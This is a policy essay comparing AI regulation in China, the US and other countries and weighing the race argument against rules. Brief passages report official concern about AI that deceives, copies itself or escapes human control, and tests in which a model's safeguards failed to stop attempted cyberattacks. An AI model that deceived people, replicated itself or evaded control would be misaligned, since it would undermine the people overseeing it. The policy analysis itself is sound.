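American talk of a race can also weaken the people in China who want more regulation. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, opens by declaring a race for global dominance. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai for a major AI conference around that time. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant at one meeting complained that the plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

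## Do rival states leave their own developers unregulated?

Both versions of the race argument assume that China does not let regulation hold back AI. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, made this claim in an interview before ChatGPT existed, when he argued for leaving AI alone until something bad happened. The newsletter Navigating AI Risks quotes him as saying, "China is not busy stopping things because of regulation."

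The general claim that China leaves its developers unregulated is false. Chinese chatbots need official clearance before they open to the public, and their developers must keep them within political limits. Since 2026, China has barred companies from offering virtual partners to children. Schmidt was closer to the truth about catastrophic risks, such as help with building weapons or AI that escapes human control. Officially, China takes these risks seriously, but nearly all of its rules about them are voluntary.

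### The 2023 rules

China's main rules on generative AI (AI that produces text, images, audio or video) date from July 2023. The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), issued them with six other agencies, according to China Briefing's *How to Interpret China’s First Effort to Regulate Generative AI Measures*. According to the consultancy Asia Growth Partners, the rules require a provider's output to align with "socialist core values" and not be illegal, harmful or false. The provider must also secure its data sources, protect privacy, prevent discrimination and handle complaints.

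The April 2023 draft was harsher. It would have required every provider to get a security assessment before launch and to guarantee that its training data was accurate. It would also have given companies three months to retrain any model that produced banned content. The final *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* omit that deadline, require the assessment only for services "with public opinion attributes or the capacity for social mobilization", and call for effective steps to improve the training data.

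The narrower wording still covers practically any chatbot that the public can use. The more important limit is that the measures don't apply to a company that develops a model without offering it to the public in mainland China. A lab can therefore train a model of any ability and use it internally without asking the CAC.

### How a chatbot gets clearance

The developer tests its own model first. TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, published the pass marks in February 2024, and a national standard with much the same approach replaced them in November 2025. Under the 2024 version, the developer checks at least 4,000 pieces of training data by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable. It then needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, from inciting subversion to leaking trade secrets. At least 90% of the model's answers to a sample of 1,000 questions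 must be acceptable.

Two more tests concern refusals. The model has to refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, but no more than 5% of a separate set that it ought to answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system, history and culture, so a developer can't pass by making its chatbot refuse to discuss China at all.

TC260 also told developers to watch for models that deceive people, copy themselves or help to make biological weapons, but it set no pass mark for any of these.

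The company sends its results to the provincial office of the CAC, which can test the chatbot itself before passing the application to Beijing. The company separately files a description of its algorithm. A business that builds an app on a cleared model completes a simpler local registration. By the end of 2024, the CAC had cleared about 300 services.

Officials have 30 working days to process a complete algorithm filing. The 2023 measures give no deadline for the wider review, which commonly takes several months. Baidu showed Ernie Bot to invited users in March 2023 and opened it to everyone on 31 August, but that gap is only a rough measure of the delay because the rules didn't take effect until mid-August.

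A service that fails review can't lawfully open to the mainland public until its developer fixes the problem. If a company launches without clearance, or its cleared chatbot breaks the rules, regulators can warn it, order changes and suspend the service. The final measures dropped the draft's fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), but China's data and privacy laws allow much larger ones.

### Labels, companions and agents

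Since September 2025, providers in China have had to label AI-generated content, with a visible label for viewers and a hidden one in the file's metadata that lets platforms trace where the content came from. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the CAC sanctioned the video editor Jianying and the image generator Jimeng AI for labelling violations. Both belong to ByteDance, so enforcement reaches the largest companies.

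The CAC also runs campaigns against AI misuse. According to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), one had removed more than 5.6 million pieces of content and dealt with over 2,400 websites and apps by September. The regulator supplied these totals to Xinhua, a state news agency. They are weak evidence of pressure on the companies that train models, because many of the cases involve ordinary users, such as people who cloned a celebrity's voice. However, Xinhua also reports that the makers of Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot tightened their review of training data and output.

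The newer rules cover more than content. In *China's new AI rules*, Zhao explains that the earlier ones gave little guidance on ethics, human-like chatbots or agents (programs that carry out tasks with limited supervision). A 2026 regulation on companion chatbots bans virtual partners and virtual family members for minors. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* notes that the final text strengthened child protection but dropped requirements that companies would have struggled to meet at scale. Regulators made a similar compromise in 2023.

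Under guidelines that the CAC and other agencies issued in May 2026, developers of AI agents should get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. *AI Regulation China Sets 24 Civil Liability Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that in September the Supreme People's Court issued 24 articles on civil liability for deepfakes, voice cloning and AI's factual errors. The articles apply existing laws, so they clarify companies' liability without adding a new statute.

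China added an article on AI to its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, but it creates no new duties for developers. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* points out that the article is in a chapter about what the state will support.

### Evidence that the rules change the models

CAISI measured censorship in Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025. It asked the model politically sensitive questions in four languages and counted how many of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points the answers agreed with. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that the answers agreed with an average of about 26% of the talking points in Chinese and 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. The Chinese-language figure is about the same as for DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested.

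That is the pattern to expect if a developer trains its model to satisfy a regulator who cares about the mainland public. But the Chinese internet is censored, so a model could also pick up the party's views from its training text without any deliberate effort. American models learn from some of the same text, yet in CAISI's earlier evaluation of DeepSeek they repeated about a quarter as many of the party's narratives as DeepSeek's models did. Deliberate training is therefore probably part of the cause, perhaps along with a larger share of mainland text in DeepSeek's training data.

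CAISI wrote the questions itself, but its result is consistent with the published pass marks, which would be hard for a model to meet without some political training. This matters for the race argument because it means Beijing can get its companies to change their best models when it cares enough.

### The proposal to control AI exports

On 16 October 2026 China proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its catalogue of export controls. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (Global Times, 2026) reports that the draft would bar companies from exporting the core technology of models trained on the most sensitive national data, or of agents built for defence and critical infrastructure. The draft would also ban exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI.

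Other AI technologies would need a licence. According to 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a large model is restricted if its training took at least 10²⁶ operations, if it has at least 2 trillion parameters, or if it ranks among the world's ten best. Technology that is already public is exempt.

| Model | Test it meets | Weights | Position under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Over 2 trillion parameters | Public | Exempt |
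| Qwen3.8-Max | Over 2 trillion parameters | Open version public | Open version exempt |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Among the world's top ten | Public | Exempt |
| Ernie 5.0 | Over 2 trillion parameters | Closed | Restricted |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro took only about a tenth of the threshold in compute, so the ranking test is doing most of the work for efficient models.

Companies could still use a restricted model to serve foreign customers. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft does not cover access through apps, websites and programming interfaces. A company would need permission to install an unpublished model on servers abroad, license the technology to a foreigner or sell it. 荣 connects the draft to Manus, an AI agent company that moved from China to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. In April 2026, Chinese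 regulators ordered the two companies to cancel the deal, and by August they had.

The exemption covers models whose weights are already public, so a new model doesn't qualify until its developer publishes it. The commerce ministry promised simplified licensing for open-source exports, which suggests that some future releases could need approval first. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* nevertheless concluded that the controls are "not the end of open weight". Chinese lab leaders said in July that no one in government had pressed them to close their models, though Reuters reported the same month that officials had discussed limits on foreign access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai.

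The public consultation closed on 15 November, but companies have had to register certain technology transfers since the day the draft came out. The system restricts what Chinese developers can transfer to foreigners but leaves them free to build whatever they like at home. It therefore does very little to address American fears of a more capable Chinese model. It could do more to address fears of criminals downloading such a model, if Beijing ever used the licences to hold back dangerous weights.

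### Is Chinese regulation really lenient?

In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang argues that China's AI rules offer the public little protection and that the state uses them mainly to signal to industry that it wants growth. Local AI laws, for instance, coordinate companies, researchers and officials to speed up development. She thinks outsiders are wrong to see the rules as a restraint on the industry. This leniency may give Chinese firms a short-term advantage over American and European ones, but she doesn't recommend it because she expects regulators who wait too long to face accidents or even disasters.

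The changes between the 2023 draft and the final measures support her argument, as does the companion rule. TC260 also calls innovation the "first priority" in its latest safety framework. Her argument is weaker on politics, because a Chinese provider has to show that its model refuses the questions it is required to refuse before anyone can use it. American developers don't need such approval for what their chatbots tell the public about the government.

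China's 2021 crackdown on technology companies can also be interpreted in two ways. Navigating AI Risks argued in 2023 that Beijing doesn't put AI leadership above everything else, and pointed out that the crackdown had reduced the companies' market value by $1 trillion. But an earlier article by Zhang, which Abiri cites, describes the crackdown as partly a way of pushing those companies out of online shopping and into core technologies such as AI. If she is right, it is evidence that Beijing will accept large losses to get what it wants, including more AI.

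The comparison with the United States has also changed since Zhang wrote. China has added rules on AI content labels, AI companions and AI agents, while the US federal government has mostly tried to remove rules. Chinese companies may still face lighter regulation than European ones, but it is much less clear that they face lighter regulation than American ones, except on frontier risk.

### Catastrophic risks

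Content rules do almost nothing about the worst dangers. A chatbot can handle every question about Taiwan as the CAC requires and still help someone break into a hospital's computers. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, finds that Chinese regulators concentrate on content and that the labs treat safety largely as a compliance matter. This is consistent with British and American tests in which Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks.

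Official Chinese documents discuss the danger of losing control of AI in increasingly strong terms. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces the subject to a safety framework of September 2024, which raised the possibility that a future AI might obtain resources, replicate itself and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added preventing loss of control as a principle. The committee TC260 warns in its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) that AI is starting to speed up its own improvement, and that people may not be able to foresee or control where this leads. The document also has safety guidelines for developing models and an appendix on managing the risks of agents.

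This framework is guidance, so a developer that ignores it breaks no rule, although Mills describes it as extending oversight to agents and open-source models. TC260's 2024 pass marks for chatbots were also guidance until regulators began using them to decide which services to clear. The CAC also guided the work on the new framework, so it could make parts of it conditions for clearance without a new law.

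Company promises are a weaker restraint. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* records that 17 Chinese companies endorsed a set of safety commitments. Issue *#26* records that 13 signed a separate set on agents in February 2026. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* says DeepSeek was missing from a second round of commitments in 2025. It also found that none of the Chinese companies that made safety pledges at the 2024 Seoul summit had kept them, though it called compliance patchy worldwide.

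Testing has advanced further than the promises. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab, working with the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, published a detailed process for managing frontier risks and results from its own tests. Concordia also runs a public monitor of risks from leading models. It reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving but protection against loss of control had stagnated, and in August that its risk indices had risen severalfold. Concordia has a professional interest in showing that China takes safety seriously, so these unflattering results are fairly credible.

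Government institutes run their own tests. CAICT, a research institute under China's industry ministry, evaluated 15 models from three companies in July 2025. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT's tests have found high risks, but that most of the published results don't identify the models. Customers therefore can't tell which models to avoid, and the developers aren't embarrassed. In July 2026 the authorities began building a new safety benchmark, though *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) mentions data leaks and hallucinations as its concerns, which are far less serious than bioweapons.

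Priorities also differ within the Chinese system. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a state-linked think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority. China's counterpart to the British and American safety institutes launched in February 2025, but its Chinese name describes it as a research network. Carnegie Endowment (2025) studied it in detail. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that the agencies with authority over AI in both countries lack the expertise to evaluate frontier models.

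The fairest comparison is with the United States, which doesn't restrain its own developers very much. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million. China has no binding equivalent. But in its summer 2026 safety ratings, the Future of Life Institute failed one company from each region, China's DeepSeek, Elon Musk's xAI in the United States and France's Mistral. Mistral came last, despite operating under the European Union's AI law.

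There are signs that controls on Chinese models will tighten. Concordia's September briefing reported that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in stages, and its October briefing reported that Moonshot had curbed Kimi's use for cyberattacks. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) describes official plans, announced in November, for standards that would cover a model from its development onwards. These would close the largest gap in the 2023 measures, but the plans have no date. In *The AI arms race has a new front*, Thorbecke (2026) thinks that the Chinese industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a minor concern.

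Beijing has not agreed to go slower. Its foreign ministry dismissed the American companies' September proposal as "fearmongering" (Lee, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*), even though Xi Jinping insists that AI must stay under human control. The third premise is roughly right about a rule that would delay frontier training, since Chinese law would impose no similar delay, but it is wrong about a rule on deepfakes, labels or children's chatbots, which China already regulates more strictly than the United States does.

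### The law in seven other countries

Outside China, the laws of countries with national models matter mainly for a related worry, that developers will move wherever the rules are weakest.

| Country | Main AI rules | Content | Consumer protection | Frontier risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, in force January 2026 | Light, mainly labels | Moderate | Binding duties for very large models |
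| Japan | AI Promotion Act, 2025 | Light | Light | Voluntary |
| India | Guidelines of 2025, synthetic media rules of 2026 | Fairly strict | Light | Voluntary |
| Vietnam | AI law, in force March 2026 | Strict, mostly under older internet laws | Moderate | Light |
| Kazakhstan | AI law, in force January 2026 | Moderate | Moderate | Light |
| United Arab Emirates | No general AI law by the end of 2025 | Strict, under media and cybercrime laws | Light, with some protection for children | Voluntary |
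| Russia | No general AI law by the end of 2025 | Strict, under general censorship laws | Light | Voluntary |

Vietnam and Kazakhstan chose broad laws that sort AI systems by risk, much as the European Union does. Kazakhstan bans systems that manipulate people or give them social scores. Japan's law, by contrast, lets the government investigate harmful uses of AI and advise the companies responsible, but has no penalties. India decided in 2025 to rely mostly on existing laws, then tightened its rules on synthetic media in February 2026, requiring labels and the removal of content within three hours of an official order.

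The United Arab Emirates and Russia come closest to leaving their developers alone, at least outside politics. Both punish people for spreading false or forbidden information, including text generated by a chatbot. Neither had a law requiring anyone to test powerful models for dangerous abilities.

South Korea, unlike China, has a binding rule on frontier risk. It requires developers to assess and reduce the risks of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. SK Telecom's A.X K1 was trained with about a fiftieth of that. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $22,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

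## How much does regulation slow a developer, and what does a lost lead cost?

The lost-lead version of the race argument holds only if regulation would delay American developers by more time than they can spare, and if losing that time would be worse than the harm the rules would prevent. Most of the rules that legislators have proposed for frontier models would delay developers by days or weeks, while CAISI estimates from its tests that the American lead is about eight months. A long halt could use up that lead, and so could a regulatory system that permanently slowed research. It is much harder to judge how much the lead matters, because that depends on whether AI that helps to build better AI can turn a small advantage into an overwhelming one.

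### From disclosure to a halt

The table sorts six kinds of rule by how long each would probably delay a large developer if its rivals carried on as before.

| Rule | What the developer has to do | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish its safety policy and report serious incidents | Days at most |
| Outside testing | Let evaluators examine its models and records | Days to weeks, or none if work continues meanwhile |
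| Pre-release review | Wait while the government tests a finished model | The length of the review |
| Liability | Pay for harm its models cause | Hard to predict |
| Licensing | Get permission to train or release a model | Weeks or months, or indefinite if refused |
| Halt | Stop training more capable models | One month for every month it lasts |

The delay caused by liability is hard to estimate because liability rules set no waiting time. A company can buy insurance or fix the problem if it knows what it would have to pay for, but otherwise it may hold a model back for months. Abiri argues that uncertain liability paralyses developers.

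How much licensing slows a developer depends on what the licence is for. China's months-long clearance for chatbots doesn't stop developers from training new models in the meantime, but a licence to begin training would delay the research itself.

Halts can also be conditional. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) discusses a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Each company would set limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, and would stop at each limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. The length of a halt would depend on progress in safety research, so nobody can work out in advance how far it would set a developer back. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, likes the idea of shared measures but thinks loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

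### What testing costs

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander estimated the cost of the milder rules, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. These laws mainly require the largest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties. Two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, already run similar tests, on budgets he put at $5 million and $15 million a year. He assumed OpenAI would have to spend $25 million to do the same work.

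Alexander expected GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so testing would add about 0.1% to the lower figure. People at AI labs told him that most of the cost would come from staff, complexity and delay, and suggested a total of 1%. He added perhaps another 1% for campaigners' likely next demands, such as third-party audits and chips that report their location.

Alexander then compared this with America's advantage in compute, which he took to be tenfold. If training runs cost 2% more, the advantage falls to about 9.8 times. He also equated a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years. If every doubling of compute adds the same amount of time to the lead, the 2% loss shortens it by between three and six days.

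The price of the training run is the weak point. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said that people often overestimate how much compute the company's models take. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports him saying that most of the Claude models released that year used less than 10²⁶ operations, and many used far less. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out that the figure includes post-training, though a reply there notes that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more.

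At the efficiency of South Korea's A.X K1, renting the chips for 10²⁶ operations would cost $150 million to $400 million. Alexander's $25 million of testing would be 6% to 17% of that, compared with 0.1% of a $25 billion run. Post-training tends to use chips less efficiently, so the real cost of the run may be higher, but it is very unlikely to be anywhere near $25 billion.

The $25 million is a yearly budget that would cover every model the company tests, so it should be compared with a year's research spending, not with the final run, which makes Alexander's argument look much worse. It is 0.5% of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. The 1% that lab employees suggested comes to $250 million, or 5% of the same budget. OpenAI's compute spending has grown greatly since then, so both shares are probably smaller now. Alexander's conclusion therefore mostly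 holds for the biggest companies, although the cost he used was far too high.

An American start-up with a research compute budget like that of China's Z.ai or MiniMax would have to use 12% to 18% of it for the same tests as a large developer, which is a good reason to exempt small developers. But compute is a poor way to decide which developers are small. Going by Anthropic's disclosure, a rule that applies only from 10²⁶ operations, as South Korea's does, would miss most of the Claude models of 2026.

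Anthropic underwent intensive outside scrutiny in 2026, when METR spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's small team interviewed roughly 15 employees and reviewed internal data on models, staffing and compute. Anthropic kept developing models throughout. It now plans to have evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. A company would be unlikely to volunteer for this if it caused months of delay, though a volunteer can also choose what to reveal.

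### How long would an eight-month lead last?

Suppose the United States is eight months ahead and China keeps its current pace. If a rule delays releases by *d* months and slows American research by a fraction *s*, the lead after *t* months is

$$L(t) = 8 - d - st$$

| Rule | Lead after one year | Lead after two years | When the lead is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-month review before each release | 7 months | 7 months | Never |
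| Research 5% slower | 7.4 months | 6.8 months | After more than 13 years |
| Research 20% slower | 5.6 months | 3.2 months | After 40 months |
| One halt of six months | 2 months | 2 months | Never |

The one-month review makes every model come out a month late, but the delays don't add up, because the developer can train its next model while the government examines the finished one. That changes if the review also stops the company from using the model internally. Developers now rely on their newest models to do research, so a ban on internal use could slow work on the next one.

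The delay from a rule that slows research grows over time. If the estimated $250 million cut research in proportion, it would slow research by 5%, and the developer would lose 1.2 months over two years. To slow research by 20%, a rule would have to use up roughly a fifth of a company's research resources every year, far more than any of the American bills described above would.

If the lead is only four months, a 20% slowdown erases it in 20 months, and a six-month halt puts the United States two months behind. On everyday coding and office work, Chinese models trail by only one to three months, so a one-month review could erase anywhere from a third to all of the public lead. An American company might well lose customers as a result. The delay would matter less for national security, because the company, and probably the government, would already have the better model.

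The calculation also assumes that China's pace is independent of America's. If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would probably slow down too, so the lead would shrink by less than the table shows.

### Two delays in June 2026

The US government set up a pre-release review of AI models in June 2026 and forced an unplanned withdrawal ten days later. Trump created the review on 2 June by signing Executive Order 14409. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* describes how the order requires national security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities and design a process for developers to ask whether an unreleased model is covered. The government can then have access for up to 30 days before release. A leaked draft of the order had allowed 90 days, which would cut an eight-month lead to five months, compared with seven months under the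 30-day limit.

On 12 June the U.S. government barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those inside the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic switched both models off for every customer to be sure of complying. Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns. Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

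The models were off the market for 19 days, less than the longest possible review. But each of those days probably hurt the developer more than a day of review would have, because customers had already started using the models, employees lost a research tool, and nobody knew when the models would return. A company can plan around a 30-day review, for example by preparing its launch while it waits.

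The United States kept its lead despite the withdrawal. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 about two weeks after Fable 5 came back, and Kimi K3 was still behind Fable 5. This is only one case, and 19 days is a short delay, but it is the closest thing to a real test of the claim that a delay would let China overtake the United States.

OpenAI also had a delay that month when, under government pressure, it first released its GPT-5.6 models only to customers the government had vetted. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. The point about sales is stronger, because a foreign bank that loses access to an American model without warning has an obvious reason to download a Chinese one, even if it is worse.

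Part of this risk came from the lack of clear rules. The order calls the review voluntary, but Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes it as an involuntary system of prior approval. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reaches a similar conclusion and adds that the administration reportedly finished the framework in August without publishing it. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* includes the complaint that case-by-case interventions leave companies guessing. A published law with a 30-day deadline would very likely have been easier on Anthropic than its treatment under an administration that opposes AI regulation.

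### Does regulation hold back innovation?

Economists have studied this question mostly in other industries. In 1995, Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued that well-designed environmental rules push companies into improvements that offset some or even more than all of the cost of complying, an idea called the Porter hypothesis. A 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato found that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can increase innovation in clean technology.

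Abiri cites both works to support his claim that good regulation often helps innovation. The review supports a more modest claim, because the losses it reports are small but real, and more innovation in clean technology doesn't mean more innovation overall. The equivalent for AI would be that safety rules produce better safety tools and do little damage to everything else. That would still answer the lost-lead argument, which depends on the damage being large.

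In 2023, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus made the bolder prediction that censorship could help China overtake the West. In *How China might crush the West in the race to AGI*, he noted that environmental rules had spurred the development of electric cars, and argued that censorship might similarly force Chinese developers to find new ways of controlling what their models say. China did enforce its censorship rules, but its models are still months behind the West's.

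Studies of the European Union's privacy law, the GDPR, are less encouraging. Rebecca Janssen and three co-authors studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store and found that the law led about a third of them to leave, and that the number of new apps arriving fell by half. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman found that young European technology companies raised less money after the law took effect, relative to American ones. Some of the lost apps may have had little value, for instance if they made their money by collecting data they didn't need, but others were probably useful.

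These results are more relevant to AI than results about factory emissions, but they mostly concern small companies, for which the fixed cost of compliance is a heavier burden than it is for the few, very rich frontier developers. Alexander also distinguishes rules on models from rules on the people who use them. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 requires schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI in decisions to assess it every year for discrimination, tell the people affected and let them appeal. Alexander worries that such duties could put small organisations off AI altogether. He thinks China accepts being behind in models and hopes to win by putting AI into factories, robots and weapons sooner. If he is right, a badly designed rule for hospitals could hurt America's position more than a safety test for OpenAI would.

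Europe's AI law shows the same difference between rules on using AI and rules on developing it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The duties for developers of general-purpose models had applied since August 2025. The proposal suggests that the Commission expected the rules on use to burden companies, at least until they knew how to comply, but it is little evidence of how much the law burdens frontier developers.

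Abiri also claims that investment flows towards regulated markets. By his own figures, the United States attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024 and China $9.3 billion, although China already had binding rules for chatbots and the United States had no equivalent. This makes his claim hard to believe as a general law. It doesn't prove that rules drive investment away, because money goes to California for many reasons.

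### Would developers move abroad?

Companies sometimes threaten to leave. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might pull out of the European Union if it couldn't comply with the planned AI law. Within days he said the company had no plans to leave. OpenAI has since opened offices in several EU countries.

Leaving the EU wouldn't have freed OpenAI from the EU's AI Act unless it also gave up its European customers, because the Act applies to models sold in the EU wherever the company is based. Moving makes more sense when a rule depends on where the training happens. For example, a strict American licence for training could give a developer a reason to build its data centres in the Gulf. But data centres there use American chips, and Washington can attach conditions to those.

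Small application companies can relocate more easily than frontier developers, as Manus did when it left China for Singapore. A frontier developer would have to move thousands of employees and data centres that took years to build, so relocation is a weak objection to a rule that delays it by a few weeks. It would be a more serious objection to an indefinite national halt.

### Do leads in AI last?

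If a lead disappears quickly whatever a government does, there is not much to protect.

Abiri points out that the gap between the best American and Chinese models on LMArena fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Those percentages mean little, as does the later figure of 2.7%. The gap on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, fell from 17.5 points to 0.3, but scores were already close to the maximum. Measured in months, the gap in April 2026 was still about as wide as its average since 2023.

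The lead over Chinese companies has lasted, though they usually match any particular ability within a year. Abiri persuasively attributes this to researchers publishing their methods and changing jobs, and to the falling cost of older abilities. Training a model as good as GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020 and about $450,000 two years later. The leader therefore has to keep producing new abilities to stay ahead.

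Abiri also lists three reasons to expect a lead to last. Frontier data centres cost billions, export controls restrict rivals' access to chips, and customers who have built an AI model into their office software may not bother to switch. The first two probably explain why a gap of several months has lasted despite so much copying.

In an earlier post, Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Alexander compared AI with electricity, cars and computers. Edison got rich, but America didn't gain lasting dominance from electricity, and every developed country now has it. Alexander thinks nuclear weapons were different because a country either has them or doesn't. He thinks most AI is more like stealth bombers, since a country without them still has slightly less stealthy planes. Similarly, a country two years behind in AI has worse AI, which could matter in a badly timed war but would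 seldom decide who runs the world.

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that the race has no finish line. A country could make its lead permanent only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research, or threatening it into submission. They doubt that most politicians mean any of these by winning. They also think that racing ahead helps the follower, because competitors learn from each success what works. Google published the design behind modern language models in 2017, and a small lab called OpenAI used it to overtake Google.

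Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that countries have held leads for decades in two technologies, stealth aircraft and the machines that make the most advanced chips. Both depend on factories and on know-how that is hard to write down. AI models depend more on ideas, which spread easily, but they also need advanced chips. An American lead based on chips could therefore last much longer than one based on a clever training method.

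### What if AI speeds up AI research?

The strongest argument that a lead could be decisive is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. The first country to reach that point might improve its AI so quickly that no rival could catch up.

This stopped being purely theoretical in November 2026, when METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It saw no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration over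 the next year.

The evidence has large gaps, though. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, including its analysis of several possible bottlenecks. Lorica notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Still, a doubling would be a very big change, as Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

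Models improve because developers use more compute and because they find better methods. Call the usual contributions *c* and *m*. If compute keeps growing at its old rate and total progress doubles, methods have to improve *k* times as fast as before:

$$c + km = 2(c + m), \quad \text{so} \quad k = 2 + \frac{c}{m}$$

If compute normally accounts for a third to a half of progress, *k* is between 2.5 and 3. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so output grows with the square root of each. If experiments continue at their old rate, researchers' work must therefore increase by a factor of *k* squared. Allowing for uncertainty about *k*, she estimates a factor of four to nine, and thinks the current figure may be about ten because the easy ideas are found first. Anthropic's employees informally report a factor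 of about twelve, though people often judge their own productivity poorly.

Suppose the United States is eight months ahead of China when AI starts to speed up research. In the invented example below, AI immediately doubles the pace of US research, then doubles it again every eight months. The same happens in China eight months later. Progress is counted in months of work at the old pace.

| Months since the US began to speed up | US progress | Chinese progress | Gap |
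|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −8 | 8 |
| 8 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| 16 | 48 | 16 | 32 |
| 24 | 112 | 48 | 64 |

If China always reaches the American level eight months later, but the gap in ability doubles every eight months, then after two years the United States is ahead by more than five years of ordinary progress. That lead might be enough to defeat an enemy's defences, in which case China catching up later wouldn't matter much.

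The same example is somewhat reassuring for regulators. If a rule had delayed the United States by one month at the start, the final gap would be 56 instead of 64. That is a loss of one eighth, the same proportion as when a one-month delay cuts an eight-month lead to seven. A short delay becomes dangerous only if it changes which country speeds up first, or if the war comes at exactly the wrong moment. A permanent slowdown is more worrying because it could also reduce the leader's acceleration.

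Whether progress will compound like this is disputed. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns, eventually limited by hardware and electricity, and think China may have the advantage in electricity. (They say China added more generating capacity in 2024 than the entire US grid has. It actually added about a third of the US grid's capacity, which is still several times what the United States added.) Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks METR's findings count against the most extreme version of this view, that extra research work hardly helps unless compute grows faster. He still considers later compute bottlenecks very plausible and concludes that it "could still go either way".

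The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now expects AI in 2027 that a company would prefer to its entire human research staff. But in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) call for companies to pause or substantially slow down, not for America to hurry, because they don't think anyone is on track to make such a system safe. The researcher Paul Christiano also expects very rapid progress and thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that Christiano wants a pause until safety and security are much better.

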